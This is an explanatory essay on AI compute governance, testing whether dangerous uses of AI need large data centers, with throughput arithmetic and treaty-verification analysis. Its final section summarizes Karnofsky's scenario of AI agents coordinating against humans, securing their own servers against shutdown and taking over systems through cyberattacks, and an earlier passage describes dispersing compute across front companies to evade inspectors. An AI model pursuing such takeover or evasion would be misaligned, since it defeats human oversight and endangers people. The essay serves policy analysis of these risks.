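# Whether dangerous uses of AI need large, concentrated computing power

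## The claim that dangerous AI use needs large-scale computing

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce outputs, such as an answer, computer code or a plan. Training is the earlier computation that sets the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Both use specialized chips, and several proposals for international limits on dangerous AI would enforce those limits by tracking the chips. Some would track only very large collections of them. For inference, tracking only large collections relies on the empirical claim that the most dangerous uses of AI need thousands of chips and could not be carried out on a few.

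### What inference involves and who runs it

A language model handles text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. It reads the tokens of a request, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Every token takes computation, so many AI companies charge by the token, and larger models generally need more computation for each one. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the computing a deployment needs is essentially a product of the model's size and design and the number of copies running. One copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips on their estimate, which is few by the industry's standards, whereas a model in high demand needs thousands. Even in early 2024, most AI computing went to inference, meaning running models rather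 than training them, and they cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its AI computing.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models for paying customers, mostly in data centers that belong to a handful of cloud companies. They also run them for their own research and engineering, which is called internal inference. Other firms rent chips from the same cloud companies and run models they choose. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has put online for download. In all these settings, the model may work as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor in a loop where the result of each action becomes new input. An agent that works on a task for hours can use far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question.

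Chips differ in power, so people usually compare collections of them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data center chip made by NVIDIA. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

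### Why an agreement might cover inference at all

Rules on AI computing have so far applied to training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither threshold counts inference, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. Ansari argues that this approach made sense as long as the most capable models came from a few very long training runs at a few laboratories.

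The claim makes less sense now, partly because extra inference, the computing used to run a model, can stand in for extra training. A model that reasons at length, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt, does better than the same model answering at once. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more computing in the first and largest stage of training. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>. It would fall below both thresholds but perform like models well above them. Developers also use the outputs of existing models as training data for new ones, so inference contributes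 to development too.

Once a dangerous model exists, it causes harm when someone runs it. MIRI's draft agreement focuses on preventing such models from being trained. But Scher and colleagues concede that if a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe through inference or automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, and the controls would be more invasive.

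Two proposals from November 2026 would place duties on large AI companies, but neither is designed to find a small group running a downloaded model on rented chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report, subject to outside audit, how they divide their computing between research and serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have each company log all its chip-hours by type of work, with internal inference as a separate category.

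### The argument in numbered steps

The case for leaving such small users out has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The gravest harms that people could do by running AI models need a great volume of inference.
2. A great volume of inference runs in large data centers.
3. Inspectors can find large data centers and check what runs in them.
4. An agreement can therefore watch large data centers and leave small users alone.

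Premise 1 is that dangerous uses of AI need large-scale computing, which is a stronger claim than that most dangerous inference happens at scale, as most inference of every kind does. If even one of the gravest harms can be done with a few chips, an agreement that covers only large sites may still be worth having, but its drafters are accepting that harm or relying on another policy to prevent it. The premise therefore has to be tested separately for each use, since an army of AI agents, an automated research program and a single expert's search for a weapon design may need different amounts of hardware.

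### Volume, common control and co-location

Premise 2 moves from the amount of inference a use needs to the kind of building it needs without distinguishing volume, common control and co-location. Volume is the total amount of inference a use needs, wherever it runs. Common control means that one actor directs all the chips involved, whether or not they share a site. Co-location means that the chips are in one data center or on one fast local network.

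Frontier models have usually been trained on many chips in one place, under one company's control. The chips in a training run constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers put them side by side and connect them with very fast links. In inference, the chips that hold a single copy of a large model also need fast links to each other, but two copies working on different tasks have little to exchange. Ord therefore expects inference to spread across locations more easily than training.

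Suppose a government wants AI agents to pose as ordinary people online and argue with voters in a rival country, and the campaign needs 3,000 H100s. The government rents 50 chips in each of 60 data centers through 60 front companies. Each agent conducts its own conversations, so the sites need to share little beyond instructions and a list of accounts. The campaign is large and centrally controlled, but dispersing the chips leaves a smaller physical trace at each site. Sastry and colleagues give the power draw of a server with eight H100s as 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, the whole campaign would draw about 3.8 megawatts before cooling, but each site would draw only about 64 kilowatts for it, a small addition to the load of a commercial data center.

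Volume can also occur without either of the other properties. Sastry and colleagues observe in a footnote that wide deployment takes a great deal of computing in total, but that this computing need not be centrally owned, because many individuals can download a model and run it independently. A million hobbyists with the same open-weight model may together generate an enormous number of tokens, but nobody directs that total, and it is hard to see what an agreement on large-scale use could require of any one of them.

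Volume measures the amount of computing work, regardless of how long it takes. Three thousand chips running for a month do the same work as a hundred chips running for two and a half years. How many chips a use needs therefore depends on how long the people behind it can wait. People running an influence campaign before an election cannot wait long, but people searching for a design might be able to.

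### Why negotiators like the claim

If the claim holds, verification is manageable. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide were in the largest class in 2023, with more than 100 megawatts of power capacity. They also estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than one percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022. The industry has grown a great deal since, but these figures show why the idea appeals to people, since verification rules limited to such facilities would affect few owners and almost no private citizens.

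Small-scale uses of AI are more numerous than large ones and harder to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, that arms control inspectors often work from random samples and approximations, which makes small violations difficult to tell from statistical noise. To cover small users, a verification regime would need more precise methods and would have to inspect modest clusters and even consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively and consider it morally undesirable to try.

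Governments also have practical and political reasons to focus oversight on large-scale computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a reporting system in which cloud companies would confirm that a developer had notified the authorities before giving it access to large-scale computing. The system would at first cover only large training runs, to avoid burdening smaller organizations. Governments that distrust each other would also have fewer sites to open to inspectors, and so fewer places where commercial or military secrets could leak.

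### Where the restriction came from

The restriction to large-scale computing took its present form in research on "compute governance", the regulation of AI through control of computing power, and especially in a 2024 paper by Sastry and eighteen colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They argued that chips are a better target for regulation than data or algorithms because officials can detect them, count them and deny people access to them, and because very few companies make them. They also proposed limits on this kind of regulation, the first of which was to "exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute from governance".

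Their reasons concerned the drawbacks of regulation. People use computers in nearly every part of modern life, so anyone with the power to monitor computing in general could monitor people. Controls on ordinary hardware would also burden a large part of the economy for little gain in safety. They contrasted this with industrial projects, calculating that enough cloud computing to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $100 million, more than any consumer or university laboratory could afford.

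None of this shows that small-scale inference is safe. Sastry and colleagues set it aside in the same paper, but they treat it as a real danger that computing controls would often fail to reach. They argue that rules on the use of AI cannot suffice by themselves, because single copies of a model run on so little hardware that regulators would struggle to find them, and because some uses, such as designing a pathogen, could do harm far out of proportion to their scale. They conclude that governments must regulate development too.

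Baker and colleagues kept the restriction in 2025 and explicitly applied it to deployment, which they count as large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. They wrote that it is "not clear" that people must deploy frontier AI at scale for it to be dangerous.

### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 is that the gravest harms need a great volume of inference. Showing that a few chips are enough for one such harm would refute it. In practice, "a few" could mean up to 16 H100-equivalents, since MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to keep more than that together outside monitored facilities. Lesser harms, such as a fraudster using a model on a laptop to write better emails, would not refute the premise.

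Ord's work gives reasons to think the premise could become either more or less true. If the best performance comes to depend on long reasoning, each task will take more chips, and a hundredfold increase in inference per task would cut the number of copies a given stock of chips can run by the same factor. That would strengthen the premise for harms that depend on running many copies. But an actor who cares about only a handful of tasks, such as obtaining the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, can use a lot of computation on each, which makes a wider range of models good enough. The premise could also be true today and become false later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and they warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued.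 That estimate covers only training, and the amount of hardware needed to run a model of given ability may not fall as fast.

Premise 2, that a great volume of inference runs in large data centers, would be false if someone could spread a high-volume use over many small sites without losing much speed or paying much more. The extreme case would be using hijacked or consumer machines. Sastry and colleagues are skeptical of this because they expect phones and similar devices to be unsuited to the most powerful models and too scattered for one actor to control most of them. Renting chips in ordinary data centers is a more likely option. For training, Harack, Trager and colleagues already assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to divide large runs among distant sites with little loss. They chose this assumption to be deliberately pessimistic, and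 they conclude that verification must extend to small data centers.

The argument as a whole could survive a failure of this kind. Its defenders could argue instead that one actor controls a large volume of dangerous inference, even when the computing is spread across many locations. Inspectors would then have to trace owners and customers through contracts and payments, as well as look for buildings with a large power supply.

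Premise 3 covers both finding the data centers and checking what runs in them. Evidence that a state had long kept a large AI data center secret would count against the first part. Sastry and colleagues think that most of these data centers are easy to identify from above but that some could be hidden underground or inside other industrial plants, although as of 2024 nobody had shown that an AI supercomputer could be hidden this way.

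Checking what happens inside a data center is harder. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing, and its division between training and inference, among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. The experts it cites disagree about devices built into the chips to verify more than that, with views ranging from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computations are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. Verification of inference would fail if inspectors had full access to a site and still could not distinguish a forbidden use from a permitted one. This is more plausible for inference than for training, because the chips produce tokens whether the data center is answering customers' questions or running a hostile population of agents.

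## How many chips a given amount of AI work needs

The number of chips a use of AI needs depends on two quantities. The first is the memory needed to hold one copy of the model, which an operator must have to run even a single agent. This is the main concern for someone who wants one good answer to one hard question. The second is the number of chips that each further agent adds, which is the main concern for someone who wants to run a million agents.

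### The floor: memory for one copy

A chip produces tokens quickly only if the model's parameters are in the fast memory attached to it. The floor is therefore an amount of memory:

memory for one copy = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers have usually stored each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, called quantization, shrinks the model to a half or a quarter of that size, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits but only 15 GB at 4 bits. The RTX 5090, an NVIDIA gaming card that the research institute Epoch AI lists at under $2,500, has 32 GB of memory, so the 4-bit version fits on one card with room for the text the model is working on.

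A model with 1 trillion parameters takes about 500 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses that figure for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from China. AI servers typically contain eight chips, and eight H100s with 80 GB each have 640 GB, so one server can hold the model.

Some open-weight models are now larger than that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the size of its largest model, V4-Pro, as 1.6 trillion parameters. At 4 bits it would take about 800 GB, which would fit on eight H200s, a later version of the chip with 141 GB, but not on eight H100s. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or 1,400 GB at 4 bits. In *AgentX*, a test of AI hardware by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that Kimi K3 does not fit on one server of B200s, the generation after the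 H200, and put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models in the same size range. Sixteen H100s, the limit for unmonitored sites in MIRI's draft, have 1,280 GB in total, which is enough for V4-Pro but slightly too little for Kimi K3.

The floor applies to memory, which need not belong to an AI chip. A patient operator can keep the parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower. An inspector who counted only AI chips would miss such a computer. If a model uses 25 GB of its parameters for each token and the memory delivers 100 GB per second, the computer can produce at most four tokens per second. That is too slow for a busy chatbot, but it comes to more than 300,000 tokens a day.

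### The slope: chips for each further agent

Most large models now use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides the parameters into many blocks and uses only a few for each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, called its active parameters, for each token. All 1.6 trillion count toward the floor (the minimum number of chips needed to hold the model), but only the active parameters count toward the slope (how many more chips are needed as the work increases).

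Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The rest of the calculation is a division:

tokens per second per chip = peak operations per second × utilization ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs 100 billion operations per token. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 10 percent utilization, it does 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, enough for 1,000 tokens per second. If each agent works at 50 tokens per second, one H100 supports 20 agents.

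At 20 agents per chip, 16 H100s would support 320 agents, and 100,000 would support 2 million. An operator needs either enough chips to hold the model or one chip for every 20 agents, whichever is more. Because a large model needs several chips to run at all, anyone who can run one copy can also run many agents. Fifty agents running V4-Pro, for example, would need only two or three chips at this rate, but the model does not fit on three H100s or three H200s. The operator would have to obtain a whole server, which could run 160 agents at the same rate.

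The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization and number of active parameters. Epoch AI used the same method to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It assumed utilization of 5 to 30 percent and estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Under these assumptions, an H100 would support from fewer than two agents (300 billion active parameters, 5 percent utilization) to 60 (50 billion, 30 percent).

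### Why utilization depends on batching and context

Before a chip can do arithmetic with a parameter, it has to fetch the parameter from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore process many users' requests in a batch, so that each fetch serves all of them. Epoch AI modeled this for a rack of 72 GB200s, a version of the B200 that NVIDIA sells in racks with fast links among all the chips. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Its formula gives a theoretical output of about 109,000 tokens per second for 100 simultaneous users and about 670,000 for 870. With more users than that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and output stops rising. After adding a further speed-up technique and calibrating the model against 111 measured runs, Epoch AI estimated about 400,000 tokens per second for the rack, or about 5,600 per chip.

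A company with thousands of customers can fill its batches of requests all day, so it gets far more work from each chip than a group running five agents on one server. This favors concentration, though it matters little to a group that needs only five agents.

A chip can also run fewer agents at once when they work with long texts. The chip stores intermediate results for every token an agent has read or written, so that it does not have to process the whole text again for each new token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text and leaves less memory for other agents' caches. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200s and GB300s in the world at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, a fortyfold drop. If each agent produces 50 tokens per second, each chip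 could run more than 100 agents with the shorter input and about three with the longer one.

### Measured throughput in 2026

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, nearly the same as the 50 billion in the worked example, and several groups measured its speed in 2026.

On short exchanges, with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, an H200 processes far fewer than the 1,000 tokens per second in the example. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X* reports 311 tokens per second per chip when about 52 simultaneous users each receive 26 per second. Those numbers are consistent with an eight-chip server and a count that includes input tokens, which would mean each chip serves between six and seven users. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so utilization was about 3 percent by the measure used above, compared with 10 percent in the example.

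Coding agents are harder to serve, because they work through long files and return to the same text again and again. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, built a benchmark that replays recorded sessions in which agents fixed problems in public software projects. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes inputs of 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, averaging about 27,000, with pauses that imitate the time tools take to respond. The test raises the number of simultaneous agents until responses become too slow. NVIDIA gives the results at the slowest permitted speed, 30 tokens per second, as 57.5 agents per chip on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200. (Artificial Analysis lists the slowest permitted speed as 20.)

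The H200's score probably understates what the chip can do. NVIDIA's engineers tuned the software for the GB300, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) cautions that the H200 may therefore have more room to improve. But Quilici and colleagues found that memory also limits the H200, which could serve V4-Pro to a few users at a competitive cost but didn't have enough memory to serve many.

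Their own test used even longer sessions. They recorded 393 sessions of SemiAnalysis staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed them on different chips. Half of the requests to V4-Pro had more than 88,000 tokens of input. A server with eight B300s carried 384 sessions at once, or 48 per chip, and 91 percent of the stored text that agents needed was still in the chips' fast memory. In a test of B200s with 196 sessions, the figure was 73 percent. The B300 has only 50 percent more memory than the B200, but the B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of context instead of 22 million. This is because the model's parameters take up the same space on both servers, which leaves all the extra memory for context.

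These sessions were far longer than the ones Artificial Analysis used, and Epoch AI's model implies only a handful of agents per chip. Caching probably explains most of the difference. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that chips process each input in full, but a coding agent sends nearly the same text at every step, with a little added at the end. In the SemiAnalysis recordings, chips could reuse processing from earlier steps for more than 95 percent of the input.

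The table scales each result up from one chip, assuming that the chips work in groups at least as large as those in the tests.

| Chip and workload | Agents or users per chip | 16 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, worked example | 20 | 320 | 2 million |
| H200, short exchanges | 6.5 | 104 | 650,000 |
| H200, coding agents | 1.4 | 22 | 140,000 |
| B200, very long coding sessions | 24.5 | 392 | 2.5 million |
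| B300, very long coding sessions | 48 | 768 | 4.8 million |
| GB300, coding agents | 57.5 | 920 | 5.8 million |

The worked example overestimates how many agents older chips can run and underestimates how many new ones can. Part of the reason is that a new chip like the GB300 does a little more than twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so it counts as more than two H100-equivalents. Even after adjusting for this, the GB300 supports about 25 coding agents per H100-equivalent, while the H200, which counts as one, supports 1.4. A group with 16 H100-equivalents might therefore run 22 agents or about 400, depending on which chips it bought. An agreement that counts chips by their arithmetic would treat both cases the same.

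How fast each agent has to work matters almost as much. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports the chip's total throughput, including input reused from its cache, at different speeds per user. Raising the speed from 30 to 50 tokens per second lowers a B300's throughput by about 18 percent. Going from 50 to 75 cuts throughput by a further factor of more than six, and at 200 tokens per second it is a twentieth of its level at 30. An operator whose agents must react within seconds, such as to a defender during a cyberattack, therefore needs many more chips than one whose agents can work slowly overnight.

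Whether an operator could spread the work over many small sites depends partly on how efficiently single servers run it. For now, dividing a large population of agents among ordinary eight-chip servers seems moderately less efficient than using large racks with some models, and no less efficient with others. Artificial Analysis found clear gains from running V4-Pro on full racks of 72 linked chips instead of single servers. With a smaller model, MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that single servers of B200s or B300s delivered more for their cost than the racks, partly because the software directing requests around the rack became a bottleneck. They expect NVIDIA to improve the racks' performance. SemiAnalysis puts the retail rent of a B300 at $4.25 an hour, so the eight-chip server that carried 384 sessions would cost about $34 an hour, or nine cents an hour per session.

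### How the floor and the slope fall

The requirements can change within months. *DeepSeek-V4* came out in June 2026, and in September *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduced a model with a third of V4-Pro's total parameters. Its base version, meaning the model before its final stages of training, roughly matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. At 4 bits, its 552 billion main parameters would take about 276 GB, and a separate lookup memory of 196 billion parameters would add about 98 GB. One server of eight H100s could hold all of it, whereas V4-Pro needs more.

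The slope fell too. The new model uses 16 billion parameters to write a token and 8 billion to read one. With 16 billion, the formula above gives about 3,100 tokens per second on an H100, enough for about 60 agents instead of 20. The developers also cut the main part of the KV cache to 890 bytes per token. Sessions in the SemiAnalysis test averaged about 112,000 tokens of stored context, which would take 100 MB per agent at that rate. Kimi K2.6 would need almost 4 GB for the same session, at the cache size Epoch AI assumes for it. Memory for context was the limit for many chips in the table, so the smaller cache could matter more for agents than the smaller number of active parameters.

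Knowledge is harder to fit into a small model than reasoning ability. The *DeepSeek-V4* report finds that a smaller model in the same family contains less knowledge than V4-Pro but reasons about as well when it can use more tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also reports a gap with much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Small models may therefore become good enough for writing code sooner than for work that depends mainly on rare technical knowledge.

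Prices give a broader view because they reflect improvements in models, software and chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025), based on the largest collection of benchmark prices to date, finds that the price of reaching a given score with frontier models falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell by a factor of ten or more between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. Competition can also lower prices without reducing the number of chips needed, so the number needed for a fixed result has probably fallen more slowly than the price.

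Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates, in an entry from November 2026, that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold. Improvements in chips and software thus let the same amount of nominal computing support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. NVIDIA expects a further gain from its next generation, Vera Rubin, for which it measured up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on V4-Pro. That comparison is at 160 tokens per second per user, a speed at which the current generation does poorly.

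### The lag before capabilities reach consumer hardware

The number of chips needed for a given level of performance falls over time, and eventually a single gaming card is enough. Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one top consumer card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024.

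The lag depends on what one measures. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, as of June 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters and 31 percent on GPQA-Diamond. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 33 percent with 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many. But Phi-3 Medium was still well behind GPT-4 on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, was the first consumer-sized model in the comparison to overtake GPT-4 there, two months after Phi-3 Medium. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer than the lag on benchmarks. The comparison stops in August 2025, before most of the progress in long-running agents.

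Someone with a server instead of a gaming card has a shorter wait for open-weight models to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. In cyberattack and defense skills, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Quilici and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as a further-trained version of a model with 744 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take about 372 GB of memory and fit on one server with eight H100s.

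### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) presents a simple model of how falling requirements affect the balance between small and large actors. It defines compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute. This efficiency rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to train a language model of a given capability now falls by a factor of about six each year, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

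Rising efficiency has two effects in this model. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders can do things nobody could do before. If a dangerous capability appears once models pass a certain level of performance, the largest developers reach that level first, followed by companies with medium budgets and eventually individuals. By then the largest developers have more capable models and may have found other dangerous capabilities.

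Pilz and colleagues assume that each actor has only the models it trains itself, but open-weight releases break that assumption. A group that downloads GLM-5.3 benefits from a training run it could never have paid for, and needs only enough hardware to run the model for the amount of work it wants done. The access effect therefore comes sooner for running models than for training them. Pilz and colleagues also assume for simplicity that each actor's spending stays constant, although the largest developers have kept increasing theirs, which should widen their lead.

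The access effect can make a threshold set at a fixed number of chips outdated. Suppose a harmful use takes 1,000 H100-equivalents today, and the number falls threefold each year, which is much slower than prices have fallen. The use would need about 110 after two years and 12 after four. If the number fell fivefold each year, it would drop below 16 in just over two and a half years. A treaty based on the 1,000-chip figure would be accurate when signed but would need revision before the end of a typical government's term.

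A fixed limit in H100-equivalents would not keep the permitted amount of AI work constant, because the unit measures arithmetic, not what a model can do with it. If models did five times as much with the same arithmetic each year, negotiators would have to lower a limit of 16 H100-equivalents to about three after one year and to less than one after two. The limit would then cover gaming cards.

The performance effect offers some protection, but only against harms that require outperforming an opponent. Pilz and colleagues note that in such zero-sum contests, the leaders can keep their advantage even as everyone improves. For example, a small group's agents may be much better in 2028 than in 2026 and still achieve less against a bank whose systems have improved faster. Defenders with large data centers can also run more copies of better models, for instance to detect intrusions or disinformation.

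Other harms need only a fixed level of skill. If a model is good enough to help someone make a toxic agent, a better model in someone else's data center does not make the agent less toxic. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not readily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. They add that some dangerous tools never needed much computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. For harms of this kind, a limit on the number of chips can delay access only until the number needed falls below the limit. Models that fit on 16 chips are already below it, so the limit does not delay access to them.

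## Large populations of AI agents

Every working agent uses part of a chip's capacity, so a large enough population of agents seems certain to need large data centers. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, explains why such populations could be dangerous. It is about AI systems that turn against people, but its arithmetic applies equally to agents working for a government or a company.

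### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky assumes that someone develops an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but is no more intelligent than that. Karnofsky argues that such AI would be dangerous enough if there were a great deal of it, whereas earlier writers had mostly worried about AI far beyond human ability. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky concludes that the computing power used to create such a system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

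The result follows from a division:

copies running for one year = operations used in training ÷ operations one copy uses in a year

If training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and each copy uses 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, or about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> per year, the computation used for training would run about 300 million copies for a year. The number is large because training takes far more computation than running a single copy.

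The number is smaller for today's models. The same division gives about 6 million copies if training takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations and each agent writes 50 tokens per second with 50 billion active parameters. The real number would be a few times lower, since chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when they run a model than when they train one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likewise writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such instances would do the work of 10 to 100 million people.

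According to Karnofsky, several hundred million AI copies would be more than 1,000 times as numerous as the employees of Google or Intel and more than 100 times as numerous as the active and reserve members of the US armed forces. They would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The agents could also increase their numbers by earning money to rent more chips and by researching how to run more copies per chip.

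### Which harms depend on numbers

The agents Karnofsky describes have the skills of highly paid professionals such as scientists, software engineers and financial traders. He argues that together they could build an economy at least as large as the human one, develop advanced weapons, and break into computer systems worldwide until they could control or disable most other people's equipment.

These harms depend on the number of agents to different degrees. Economic output depends on it because a hundred agents cannot do the paid work of a hundred million. In cyberattacks, the number of attackers matters relative to the number of defenders. Karnofsky thinks that agents might seize control of human weapons if they greatly outnumbered the people working on cybersecurity, but the defenders can run agents too. Weapons research depends less clearly on numbers. Building an arsenal takes a lot of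 labor, but designing one biological weapon might take only a few capable agents and some time, and a million more agents would add little.

The argument also needs the agents to act together. Karnofsky argues that what matters is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans, if the systems have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. This is his reply to the common objection that no single actor's agents could overpower everyone else, because many companies and governments will have AI. If each agent does what its owner wants, a hundred million agents divided among thousands of competing firms would not act as a single force. If the agents do coordinate, an agreement that adds up chips by owner would miss their combined strength, because each owner's share could look modest.

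Another objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the agents but expects that a large population would find a way to secure its own servers, probably with human help. In the scenario Karnofsky considers most likely, though, companies would create most of the agents openly and for profit, in ordinary data centers. Inspectors could find those data centers and count the chips without realizing that anything was wrong.

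### How many agents today's chips could run

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), written for Epoch AI, bases its estimate on the company's hardware and uses GPT-5 as the model. It defines a digital worker as the amount of AI work that matches one person's eight-hour day on tasks that AI can already do.

They first estimated how many tokens OpenAI produced each day. From press reports, they put its inference hardware at about 480,000 H100-equivalents, enough for around 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day after allowing for low utilization. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is 10 to 100 trillion tokens. As a check, they took ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages, assumed 4,000 tokens each, and added a quarter for other customers, which gave about 20 trillion. The median of their combined estimate was 19 trillion.

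They then estimated in two ways how many tokens match a person's working day. People think at around 380 words per minute, which makes about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may be worth less than a token of human thought, so they also looked at software tasks timed by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a full day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

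Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Its one-line summary of the work gives a higher figure, "tens of millions". The estimate does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not do at all.

Other researchers have estimated the number of AI workers by dividing the available computing power by that of a human brain, often put at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. For OpenAI's hardware, this gives about 100,000 workers, roughly 70 times fewer than counting tokens does. Counting tokens seems the better method for language models because it measures what they use on actual tasks, while nobody knows how closely a brain's operations correspond to a chip's.

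The median is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, close to the 20 agents per chip in the previous section's worked example. Sixteen chips, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, would support about 230 workers. Across Epoch AI's interval, that number would range from 13 to 10,000.

Estimates of this kind also depend on whose chips they count. Karnofsky's estimate counts only the computing power of one training run. This makes sense for the first months after a breakthrough, when a company might keep its model secret and most other chips would be under contract to other customers. Later, the estimate could be much too low. A company whose agents could do any remote job could outbid almost everyone for rented chips, and if the model's weights leaked, people everywhere would run it. The estimate would then need to count most of the world's AI computing power.

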